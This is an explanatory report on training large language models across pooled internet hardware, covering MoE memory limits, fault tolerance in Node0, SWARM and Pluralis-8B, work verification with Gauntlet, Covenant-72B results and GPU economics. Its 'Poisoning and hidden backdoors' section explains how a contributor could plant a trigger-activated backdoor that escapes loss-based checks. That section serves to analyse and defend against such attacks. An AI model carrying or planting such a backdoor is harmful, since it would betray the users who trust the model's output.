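*FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has each node store only the shared weights and some of the experts instead of a full copy of the model. The nodes still train alone for many steps and then average the weights they have in common. When the router picks an expert that the node does not have, the token skips that expert. In a test with a 150-million-parameter model, skipping also made training up to 1.4 times as fast, because the missing experts took no computing time.

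A DMoE layer skips an expert only after a failure, but FoMoE skips experts routinely. If a node holds half of the experts, a typical token misses half of the ones its router picked. Sani and colleagues found that perplexity got worse as each expert had fewer copies, and that about four copies gave the best balance. Their main experiments used a model with only 54 million parameters. For 100 billion parameters, they calculated cost and speed, assuming sites with data-centre hardware and links of at least 1 gigabit per second. These results don't show whether large models, especially ones that have to reason, can do without so many experts during training.

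The table applies each method to DeepSeek-V3, counting 16 bytes for each weight being trained and 2 bytes for each frozen weight. The figures for SPES and FoMoE are based on the assumption that each node trains one expert per layer.

| Method | What a node stores | Memory | 24 GB cards per node | What nodes exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | the whole model, all in training | 10.7 TB | 448 | weight changes, once per round |
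| SPES | the whole model, mostly frozen | 1.6 TB | 68 | weights, once per round |
| FoMoE | shared weights and one expert per layer | 314 GB | 14 | weights, once per round |
| Expert parallelism or DMoE | up to 34 experts | 24 GB | 1 | tokens, in every MoE layer |

None of these methods fits on a home GPU without sending far too much data over the network. FoMoE's figure of 314 GB of memory per node is also unrealistically low, because a node holding only one of the 256 experts in each layer would skip nearly every expert its tokens needed. A node holding a quarter of the experts would need 2.9 TB. The 17 billion weights outside the routed experts are an obstacle in themselves, since they take up 34 GB as 16-bit numbers even without gradients or optimiser state.

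More compact number formats would reduce these figures somewhat. DeepSeek stored Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32, which saves 4 of the 16 bytes per weight. But FoMoE's memory use per node would have to fall by more than 90% to fit on one card. A pool of home machines would therefore have to split the shared weights as well, and run groups of cards that exchange tokens constantly. A small data centre could do this more easily, because a server with eight B200s has about 1.5 TB of memory, and a few such servers could hold a complete copy and exchange tokens over fast links.

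### Load balance and specialisation

In any MoE model, the router can start sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router picks them even more often, and the other experts go mostly unused. In a pool, the imbalance also slows the work, because the other machines have to wait for those that hold the popular experts.

The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method. It gave each expert j a bias bⱼ and picked the eight experts with the highest values of

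sⱼ + bⱼ

where sⱼ is the router's score. After each step, the software lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised that of every underused one by the same amount. If expert A scores 0.60 and expert B 0.58, and A is overloaded while B is underused, B overtakes A after about ten steps. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. Their shares in the result still depend on s alone.

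DeepSeek reports that this balanced the load well enough for every token to reach all its chosen experts. Open Athena set a fixed limit on how many tokens each GPU could accept, and Wojdyla reports that this dropped 3.4% of the token-to-expert assignments. A pool could use DeepSeek's method too, since the machines would only have to report how many tokens each expert received. But instead of the equal loads that suit 2,048 identical GPUs, a pool of home machines should aim to give slow cards fewer tokens than fast ones.

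Balance is harder to achieve when nodes have different text. In the SPES and FoMoE experiments, every node drew a random sample from the same collection. Real participants might contribute their own data, in their own languages, and an expert that only one node trains would learn from that node's text alone. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical analysis includes a term for how much the text differs between nodes, which is zero when all nodes draw from the same text and otherwise weakens the guarantee that training works. Sani and colleagues suggest moving experts between nodes from time to time, but in their tests with uniform data the extra traffic outweighed any benefit.

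Specialisation also conflicts with reliability. An MoE model gains from having many experts only if they learn different things, but a pool copes best with missing machines if the experts can stand in for one another. Ryabinin and Gusev expected a DMoE model trained on unreliable hardware to learn experts with overlapping skills on its own. That would make the model more robust, but some of its weights would store the same knowledge twice. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they merged experts. Merging for far fewer than 12,500 steps left the experts poorly trained, and merging for far longer made them too alike.

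## Unequal, unreliable and untrusted machines

A pool of consumer GPUs has to cope with cards of very different speeds, owners who leave without warning, and people who may cheat, whereas a company's data centre trains a model on thousands of identical GPUs that the company owns and monitors. The closest real test on consumer hardware is Node0, a public run that Pluralis held in September 2025. According to Snewin, more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world helped train a model with 7.5 billion parameters, though it was a dense model rather than an MoE.

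### A public run on consumer GPUs

Node0 split the model's layers into pipeline stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. These machines, called workers, each used a GPU to do the calculations for one stage. Other machines, called trainers, needed no GPU. A trainer sent a piece of text to a worker in the first stage, passed the result to a worker in the next stage, and later sent the gradients back in the opposite direction.

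Some workers had connections of only 80 Mbps, and their cards differed greatly in speed. A T4, an older cloud GPU, takes 0.25 to 0.35 seconds for a batch that an RTX 3090 gaming card finishes in 0.04 to 0.07. If a stage has one of each, taking 0.30 and 0.05 seconds per batch, and splits 70 batches equally between them, the T4 needs 10.5 seconds and the RTX 3090 is idle for most of that time. Giving 10 batches to the T4 and 60 to the RTX 3090 would let both finish in 3 seconds.

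Trainers therefore timed each worker's replies and sent more work to faster workers. At first they put newcomers at the front of the queue to measure their speed quickly. But slow machines that kept joining and leaving then received too much work, so Pluralis moved newcomers to the back.

A machine that joined during training also had to catch up with a model that kept changing. It downloaded the current weights and optimiser state of its stage, 2.4 GB per layer, which takes four minutes per layer at 80 Mbps. A round is the time a stage takes to collect enough text for one optimiser step, and Pluralis allowed these downloads to begin only in the first tenth of a round. The new machine could start work up to five rounds behind the others. If the download took longer than five rounds, the machine had to start it again.

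The run lasted just over three weeks and processed 36.6 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.75, and Snewin reports that it tracked a centrally trained baseline. Snewin gives no benchmark scores or throughput figure, but the totals imply an average of at most 20,000 tokens per second. Figures on Pluralis' public dashboard imply that one H100 in a data centre trains a model of similar size at about 6,700 tokens per second, so the whole pool was about as fast as three H100s. The count of 1,700 gaming cards probably includes every card that joined at some point, and Snewin does not say how many ran at once, so it is unclear how many cards it took to reach that speed.

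The work was also unevenly shared. Of 303 active participants, 78 contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, which an RTX 3090 could do in about eight hours at its full rated speed. The run took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, so the other 225 participants together did at most a seventh of it. The model was trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, a quarter of what Charles and colleagues used in their experiments. The run showed that such a pool can train a model, but it provides little evidence of how good a fully trained one would be.

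### Rerouting work when machines vanish

Node0's routing came from *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023), which describes a training method designed for cheap, unreliable machines. In an ordinary pipeline, each machine passes its results to one fixed successor, so if one machine leaves, the whole pipeline stops. SWARM gives each stage a group of interchangeable machines, and each piece of text takes its own route through them. The trainer keeps a running total of the time each machine has spent working and picks the one with the lowest total, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many pieces. If a machine doesn't answer, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and sends the same input to another machine with the same layers.

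Rerouting doesn't help when one stage loses many machines, because the remaining ones then slow the whole pipeline. SWARM therefore moves machines between stages. Every five minutes, one machine leaves the least busy stage, downloads the layers of the busiest stage and starts work there. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with a 32-hour record of cloud machines joining and leaving. In the last hour, throughput was 89% of the best possible with these moves, compared with 45% without them.

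In SWARM's main test, 400 cloud machines with one T4 GPU each trained a model for about four weeks, although the provider could reclaim any of them at any time. The model learned about as well as one trained on 128 A100 data-centre GPUs. It had 1 billion parameters but used them repeatedly, so it needed as much arithmetic as a model with 13 billion. SWARM can keep training as long as every stage has at least one machine left.

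### Copies that drift apart

Machines that hold the same layers have to average their gradients, and an unreliable machine can disrupt the averaging. Suppose there are three such machines, A, B and C. Each receives the others' values for a different third of the gradients, averages them with its own, and sends back the result. If B drops out midway, its third is not averaged, and A and C each use their own values for that third. If a fourth machine, D, joins too late for the round, it updates its weights using only its own gradients.

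In Node0 this happened constantly. In some rounds, some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. Pluralis let training continue with whatever averages the nodes had, since repeating every failed round would have taken too long. It expelled nodes that failed twice in a row.

Partial averages leave lasting differences between copies. Suppose two copies of a weight start at 1.00, and one moves to 0.90 while the other misses the round and moves to 0.95. If all later rounds succeed, both copies receive the same changes, and the gap of 0.05 remains. Node0 therefore also averaged a small part of the weights themselves every five steps, a method called sparse state averaging. When this weight's turn came, both copies would move to their midpoint. Pluralis-8B, the company's larger run in 2026, replaced gradient averaging entirely with sparse state averaging.

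Avraham and colleagues tested how much node failure this method can tolerate by making nodes drop out of averaging rounds during the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed a round, and recovered once the faulty nodes had gone. In Pluralis-8B, a node shut itself down if it failed two of its last three rounds.

Drift also makes rerouting less useful. SWARM can send the backward pass to any machine in a stage because all copies of the stage are identical. In Pluralis-8B the copies differed, so the backward pass had to return to the machine that had done the forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues tested letting any copy do the backward pass, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, a far larger penalty than compression or infrequent synchronisation caused in the experiments described earlier.

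Catching up took much longer in Pluralis-8B than in Node0. A machine that joined with outdated weights spent 400 steps only receiving averages, then another 100 processing text that did not count while its optimiser adjusted. At about 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours. A home computer lent for eight hours a night would do about one hour of useful training each night.

The contributors in that run evidently stayed longer. About 61 of their machines were online at any time for five weeks, and machines left 607 times, so each left about once every three and a half days. Avraham and colleagues mention that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 2,100 GPU-days. A machine in the pool therefore left about 600 times as often as a GPU interrupted Meta's run.

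### When an expert's only holder leaves

An MoE model copes better with a missing machine in one respect. Nothing can replace a missing stage in a dense model, but an MoE layer can carry on with its remaining experts, as Ryabinin and Gusev planned in 2020. (In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues wrote that the 2020 method needs at least 1 gigabit per second, about 17 times a typical home upload speed.)

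The damage from losing a machine depends on which experts it held. In DeepSeek-V3, a 24 GB card could hold the training state of 34 experts. If all 34 came from one layer and the router used all experts equally often, losing the card would deprive 69% of tokens of at least one of their eight experts in that layer. If the card instead held one expert from each of 34 layers, only 3% of tokens would lose an expert in each of those layers. But a token would then have to visit more cards per layer, which would bring back much of the traffic avoided by keeping a layer's experts together.

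If no other machine has a current copy of those experts, the pool loses everything they have learned since their holder last saved them elsewhere. Uploading the full training state of 34 experts takes 53 minutes at 60 Mbps. Uploading only their weights, as 16-bit numbers, takes about seven minutes, but the replacement machine then has to rebuild the optimiser state. Without any saved copy, the pool would have to start again with untrained experts or copies of similar ones. A restored expert also matches the rest of the model less well at first, because the router and the other layers have kept changing since it was saved.

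The obvious answer is to keep several copies of each expert. One copy of all DeepSeek-V3's routed experts would fill 437 cards of 24 GB. If each card left about as often as the machines in Pluralis-8B, those 437 would lose roughly 125 a day. If replacing a card took an hour, a pool with two copies would lose both copies of some experts about three times a day. With three copies, it would lose all three copies of some experts about once every 19 days.

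That is manageable, but the calculation treats departures as independent. In Pluralis-8B a large group of contributors left at once, perhaps because of a fault at a cloud provider, and such an event could remove all three copies. Extra copies are still useful because each can process different tokens, but their holders have to average with one another. The 17 billion weights outside the routed experts also need copies, and if every copy of any of those weights were lost, training would stop, just as it does with a dense model.

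### Checking work

If a pool pays its members, some will try to earn money without doing the work. Snewin gives the example of a worker that sends random gradients, which take almost no computation to produce. Node0 checked only that participants ran unmodified software, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification.

The most direct check is to repeat the work. If two machines do every task, the pool needs twice as much computing power, and a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which machine is at fault. Adding a third machine can settle that, but triples the original computation. Spot-checking 1% of tasks adds only about 1%. On average, someone who fakes every task would be caught after 100 tasks, but someone who fakes one in ten would still have a 37% chance of escaping detection after 1,000. Spot checks may be enough to make cheating unprofitable if the penalty is large,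 but a few bad results would get through.

Gauntlet avoids repeating the work by measuring whether it helped. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how they used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could join. A participant called a validator takes the current weights θ and a contributor's pseudo-gradient Δ, and computes

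score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where L is the loss on a random sample of text and β is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.700 to 2.698, the score is 0.002. A random update would probably raise the loss and get a negative score. Scores vary a lot from one round to the next, so Gauntlet ranks the contributors it has tested against one another and updates a long-term rating, much as chess ratings work.

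A lazy contributor could still copy someone else's pseudo-gradient. To prevent this, Gauntlet gives each contributor its own text to train on and compares the score on that text with the score on random text:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on own text − score on random text)

The constant γ sets how slowly μ changes. An honest contributor's update usually helps most on the text it trained on, so the sign is usually +1 and μ becomes clearly positive. A copier's update has no special connection with the assigned text, so the signs cancel out and μ stays near zero. The final score is μ times the rating. Each late, malformed or outdated submission multiplies μ by 0.75, so five of them reduce it by more than three quarters.

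Scoring needs only forward passes on small samples, and the validators tested only five contributors per round. But validators need enough hardware to run the whole model. The validator with the most money at stake also published the list of the 15 contributors whose updates would count. Gauntlet pays contributors in proportion to the square of how far their score is above the lowest, so someone twice as far above it earns four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage people to combine their GPUs into one strong entry, which puts the owner of a single gaming card at a disadvantage. In the Covenant-72B run, which also used Gauntlet, they kept slightly more contributors active than they needed so that a spare could quickly replace anyone who left.

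Gauntlet scores updates to the whole model, but a home machine in a pipeline changes only a few layers, and the loss also depends on the others. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating each machine's contribution by sampling different routes through the pipeline. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes integrity checks at each stage and adapts them to SWARM. An MoE model would need finer checks, on individual experts, but a random sample of text may contain few tokens that use a given expert.

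### Poisoning and hidden backdoors

People who want to damage or manipulate a model are a harder problem than people who want easy money. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious contributors, and that a single enormous update could disrupt the model before the contributor's score fell. They guard against enormous updates by scaling all updates to the same size before averaging, so with 15 updates, each has a fifteenth of the influence. Covenant-72B used a similar rule based on the median update size.

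Equal scaling does little to stop a patient attacker from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a request includes that phrase. To plant the backdoor, a contributor could train on the assigned text as required and add some documents that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and Gauntlet would reward it because random samples would almost never contain the trigger. Gauntlet allows extra data by design because it may improve the model. Other contributors' updates would dilute the attacker's, but they wouldn't specifically train the model to ignore the trigger.

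Companies face a version of this problem too, because they collect training text from websites, where anyone can plant poisoned text. But they can filter the text before training and record what they used. In a permissionless run, strangers change the weights directly and nobody else sees what they trained on, so the model's users would have to trust every contributor. If someone found a backdoor after release, it might be impossible to tell who had planted it or whether there were other backdoors.

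Splitting a model by experts could make an attack easier. In SPES, only one node trains each expert, so a malicious node owner would control that expert completely. If several people train copies of an expert and average them, each person has less influence, and a large difference between copies can be a sign of an attack.

### Engineering costs or limits

Epoch AI believes that unequal, intermittent machines and problems of trust will not ultimately prevent large-scale pooled training. It expects using such machines to take a lot of engineering work and cites SWARM as evidence that this is feasible, but it offers no comparable evidence about trust.

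The evidence on differences in speed supports Epoch. In one of Avraham and colleagues' tests, some machines did ten times as much work as others in the same stage, and the model generally learned about as well as on equal machines. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second while machines joined and left. Per unit of rated computing power, that was 63% of the throughput of H100s in a data centre. A pool with that efficiency needs about 1.6 times as much rated computing power to match the data centre's throughput, which adds considerable expense but does not rule out training this way.

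However, Pluralis kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. It alone ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the pool's computing power. It also had four machines in each of the five middle stages. If these were as fast as its other machines, Pluralis supplied over half the total. Contributors' machines sent their weights to be averaged, but only Pluralis' machines did the averaging, so that a departing contributor couldn't disrupt a round of averaging. A central service decided who could join.

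Coordination also slowed once contributors' machines joined, even with only about 60 online. Reading and writing the shared directory took nine to ten times as long because requests had to pass through slow connections. Pluralis has since changed this part of the system and lists a new store for coordination data among the features it tested in its 13-billion-parameter run. It is unknown whether the new design would work with tens of thousands of home machines.

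Drop-outs therefore become a bigger problem the more often people leave. The problem is manageable for machines that stay for days, but a seven-hour catch-up period rules out most computers that their owners switch off every night. Faster ways of catching up could change that.

Trust looks more like a real limit, at least for a pool open to anyone. The failure tests in Avraham and colleagues' report covered machines that hung or crashed, but not owners who tried to corrupt the model. Pluralis expects a long run to attract such people eventually. Spot checks and Gauntlet can probably make shirking unprofitable, but neither can show that a model has no backdoor. Admitting only people who can be identified and held responsible, as earlier runs did, could reduce the danger, but the pool would have fewer machines and would no longer be permissionless.

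## How large pooled training runs have been and could become

Limits on who may join a pool also limit its size, and pooled runs have so far been small. Covenant-72B, the largest known pooled run, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used seven times as much, and Grok 4 probably about a thousand times as much. Pluralis-8B, the largest run in which most contributors used consumer GPUs, took one-fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

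The table lists the main runs. The FLOP figures follow the 6-FLOP rule, except that Avraham and colleagues measured the one for Pluralis-8B.

| Run | Type | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | dense | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | up to 14 nodes, approved |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | dense | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | approved |
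| Node0 (2025) | dense | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | consumer-grade GPUs | over 1,700 GPUs in all, open |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | dense | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 8 B200s each | up to 20 at a time, open |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | dense | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | mostly consumer GPUs, plus Pluralis' own machines | 330 contributor nodes in all, open |
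| Orion-100B (2026) | dense | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | one company |
| SPES 2B (2026) | MoE | 2.1 billion (0.8 active) | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 16 L40S | one research group |
| SPES 7B (2026) | MoE | 7.3 billion (1.6 active) | 500 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 32 A800s | one research group |

SPES is the only MoE entry. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 9.4 billion parameters, 3.1 billion of them active, on 400 billion tokens. Training it took about 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixty-fourth of what Covenant-72B took. They started from a dense model that was already trained, and stopped early because they ran short of computing power. All the larger runs were of dense models, so they provide no direct evidence that MoE models suit pooled hardware.

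Parameter count alone can be a misleading measure of a training run's size. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run by the start-up Macrocosmos as the largest pretraining run over the open internet. It had the largest model, but the company stopped the run after about two days because of cost, when the model had been trained on one token for every 90 parameters. A full run at 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years at the same speed.

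Orion-100B was a fairly successful test of pipeline parallelism over the internet. Each of its 48 GPUs held one of the model's 16 stages, and while training they worked about 65% as fast as GPUs in one building would have. But they were in five data centres, with a median upload speed of 856 Mbps, 14 times that of a typical home. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The company also runs a network for home computers, Train at Home, which Cruz says needs more work before its speed and learning are acceptable.

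### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant-72B's participants each trained separately for 20 minutes per round and exchanged their SparseLoCo updates through commercial cloud storage. Gauntlet accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round, and on average from 16.9 of the roughly 24 who submitted. At least 70 participants took part at some point, the number news reports tend to give.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with earlier pooled models and with three models trained in ordinary data centres (LLM360 K2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text.

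| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | pooled | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | pooled | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
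| Consilience 40B | pooled | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |

K2 is the most useful comparison because it used only 15% more computation than Covenant-72B. The two models' average scores are almost the same, which suggests that pooling with around 17 participants reduced quality only slightly. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU over the 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B is weaker evidence. The final stage of Covenant-72B's training used 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, mathematics and code, and Lidin and colleagues found that this improved its scores on the more complex tasks. They think that differences in data and training recipes explain most of the gaps between the models, whichever model is ahead.

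After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B followed instructions better than K2's chat version, but did much worse on school-level mathematics problems (63.9% against K2's 79.0%) and on a set of hard reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%).

The earlier pooled models did less well. INTELLECT-1 scored below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, though LLaMA-2-7B was trained with 40% more computation. Epoch AI estimates that, on a broader index of capabilities, INTELLECT-1 is about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model trained at about the same time with a similar amount of computation. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU and scored below INTELLECT-1 on every test, despite using nearly five times as much computation. This may be partly because its training text included many languages and a lot of code, while the seven tests are in English.

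Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, or 5.5% of the time, compared with about 18% for INTELLECT-1. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report on the run, gives 6%. But if the stated connection speeds are right, downloads alone would raise the share to at least a third.

The amount of training is also uncertain, because participants send only their changes to the weights and nobody can count exactly how many tokens they have processed. Covenant AI estimated the total from the number of participants and the settings they were supposed to use.

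### Why it was not a home-computer project

Covenant-72B was not trained on volunteers' home computers, though some accounts give that impression. TAO Daily's *Templar's Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* emphasises that the run used ordinary internet connections and no centralised GPU cluster, and invites readers to imagine thousands of GPUs training a model together. *Bittensor's DeepSeek Moment* (Noda, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the project "a modern version of folding@home", a reference to the volunteer project that runs on home computers.

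Anyone could join without approval, but Covenant AI told participants that they needed at least eight B200s, or equivalent hardware, to be competitive. Eight B200s cost $240,000 to $320,000, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, and draw up to 8 kilowatts, as much as 14 RTX 5090s. Cruz puts the rent for such a machine at about $50 an hour and concludes that almost no one can take part. About 160 of these GPUs were running at a time. Covenant-72B therefore belongs with the runs that join small data centres over the internet.

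The settings in Lidin and colleagues' report also allow a rough cost estimate. In each round, a participant trained on 30 batches of 192 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. Reaching 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 93,000 of these contributions at 21 minutes each, or 33,000 machine-hours. At $50 an hour, the run would cost about $1.6 million, not counting participants whose work Gauntlet rejected. A university could conceivably raise that much, but the resulting model would be comparable to those of 2023.

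Macrocosmos advertises a much lower entry price of $1.25 an hour to rent one A100, or $20 an hour for a full set of 16. This lets people with less money take part, but it does not make the training cheaper, because the 16 A100s did about a third as much arithmetic per hour as a Covenant participant's eight B200s, for 40% of the price.

### How fast pooled runs are growing

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while the largest company runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A thousandfold gap would close in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. (Epoch's own figure is five and a half.)

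More recent runs have grown much more slowly. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 at the end of 2024, and Covenant AI announced its finished model 15 months later, on March 10, 2026. The second run used eight times as much computation, which works out to growth of about fivefold per year. At that rate, pooled training would keep pace with the frontier but never catch up. Two runs are a small sample, and one very large project could restore the earlier trend. But the earlier growth started from tiny experiments, and multiplying a few GPUs by 20 is much easier than multiplying a few hundred by 20.

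If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold per year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest by December 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an April plan to train a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, on the same part of the network after a governance crisis there. The article calls the plan a bet that the reward system matters more than the people who built it.

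How long such a run would take depends on the network's speed, and the two estimates of that speed differ more than tenfold. Epoch AI put it at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in late 2025, while the settings used for Covenant-72B imply about 7 × 10¹⁶. The lower figure is more plausible, because 160 B200s would reach only 3.6 × 10¹⁷ even at their full rated 16-bit speed. It also agrees better with Epoch's conclusion that pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times before reaching the size of the largest comparable projects.

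At 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, training a dense trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than 50 years. An MoE model of the same total size, with as many active parameters and as much training text as DeepSeek-V3, would take about 18 months. An MoE design would therefore make the plan's computation far more realistic, but not its memory requirements. The training state for a full copy would take up about 16 terabytes, so each participant would need 11 eight-B200 servers instead of one.

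### Three precedents for a larger pool

Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times as large over the same connections. Because larger models also need more text, training it would have taken about 64 times as much computation, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The first is idle AI chips. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, of which the largest data centre held less than 2%. If many of the others sit unused for long periods, a pool could in theory borrow more computing power than any one site has. But these are data-centre chips, and five companies own 71% of them. The owners would have to lend them to a project that might compete with their own or their customers' models. Such a pool would also provide little evidence about what home machines can do.

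Folding@home is a better guide to what volunteers might provide. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, twice the figure that Long uses, probably because the project publishes its speed in two units. A pool running at Epoch's figure could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 six times, or three times by Long's figure, but only about a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The comparison is generous to pooled training because Folding@home reached its peak early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when volunteers had an unusually strong reason to join, and because its computers did not have to wait for one another's results.

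Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy if they are paid to run it. Based on the network's speed, Epoch AI estimated that building its capacity would cost about $30 billion. It reckons the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt data centre, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That was well above the largest known training run in 2025, but it may now be slightly below the largest runs. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost more than Bitcoin's equipment.

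Bitcoin mining machines cannot train AI models, so the people who invested in them would have to buy new hardware. They would probably choose the most efficient hardware and put it where electricity is cheap, as a company would. A pool with as much money as Bitcoin mining might therefore consist mostly of small data centres.

### Nine million graphics cards

How many gaming cards would it take to match one leading data centre? Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in training, the equivalent of roughly 500,000 H100s working at 30% of their 8-bit speed. An RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card before the RTX 5090, has a rated 16-bit speed of about 165 trillion FLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, it would contribute 33 trillion:

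3 × 10²⁰ ÷ (0.2 × 1.65 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.1 million cards

9.1 million cards × 450 watts ≈ 4.1 gigawatts

A utilisation of 20% is realistic for a well-run pool of good machines. The Pluralis-8B training run used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP over 40 days, an average of 8.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Avraham and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that this was about 22% of the machines' rated speed. But the whole pool, including Pluralis' own machines, had only about as much rated computing power as 250 RTX 4090s. A pool would have to be more than 30,000 times as large to match the Atlanta site.

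Other assumptions change the number of cards considerably. Training in 8-bit numbers, as the estimate for Atlanta assumes, could roughly halve it. Any loss in quality from pooling would increase it, and even the 1.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI infers for eight replicas would raise it from 9 million to 14 million. If owners lent their cards for only eight hours a day, the pool would need three times as many, even if the machines could catch up with the training run instantly each evening.

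Nine million is also several times the number of RTX 4090s that gamers own. In early 2025, about 1% of the computers in a hardware survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had one. Steam reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, which suggests between one and two million of these cards. RTX 5090s and other recent cards would add to the total. Manufacturers sell roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, but most are much slower. The RTX 3060, long one of the most common cards on Steam, is about a sixth as fast as the RTX 4090 and has 12 GB of memory. Matching Atlanta with RTX 3060s would take nearly 60 million cards and 10 gigawatts.

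A pool of this size is physically possible, but it would need a large share of the world's better gaming cards. Bitcoin's computers drew about four times as much electricity in 2022 as this pool would. But the right target is now Colossus 2 rather than Atlanta, and it has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Matching it would take about 21 million RTX 4090s, or 32 million if it grows to 1.8 million H100-equivalents as planned.

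### What owners would have to earn

An RTX 4090 running day and night uses about 324 kilowatt-hours a month, not counting the rest of the computer. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average for American homes in 2025, this costs $55. In parts of Europe where households pay the equivalent of 30 cents, it costs $97. Running 9.1 million cards for 100 days at the American price would use about $1.7 billion of electricity.

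Judging by Colossus 2, data-centre computers with 500,000 H100-equivalents draw around 400 megawatts, a tenth as much as home cards doing the same work. The home cards would probably cost less to buy than a data centre. About 7 million RTX 5090s, which would do the same work as 9.1 million RTX 4090s, cost $14 billion at list price, while a data centre of this size costs between $16 billion and $25 billion at the cost per H100-equivalent of New Carlisle or Colossus 2. But at household prices, the extra electricity for the home cards costs more than $5 billion a year, which would cancel the saving within about two years. People who already own a card would come out ahead as long as a pool paid them more than their electricity costs.

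That depends on what a buyer would pay for the same work elsewhere. Under the assumptions above, an H100 in a data centre does 18 times as much work as an RTX 4090 at home. OpenAI paid around $2 per H100-hour in 2025, so an hour on the 4090 is worth about 11 cents. Electricity for that hour costs nearly 8 cents in America, which leaves the owner about $25 a month to cover wear, noise and heat. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would lose about $17 a month. If pooled training needed 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality, the work would be worth only 7.4 cents an hour, and the American owner would lose money too.

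Owners could earn a worthwhile amount under more favourable assumptions. If the cards could train in 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the American owner would keep about $105 a month. At the price Macrocosmos paid for its A100s, an RTX 4090 would earn 43 cents an hour, or about $255 a month after electricity. But a buyer who could rent H100s at OpenAI's price would have no reason to pay that much, so these earnings would last only while newer chips were scarce or expensive.

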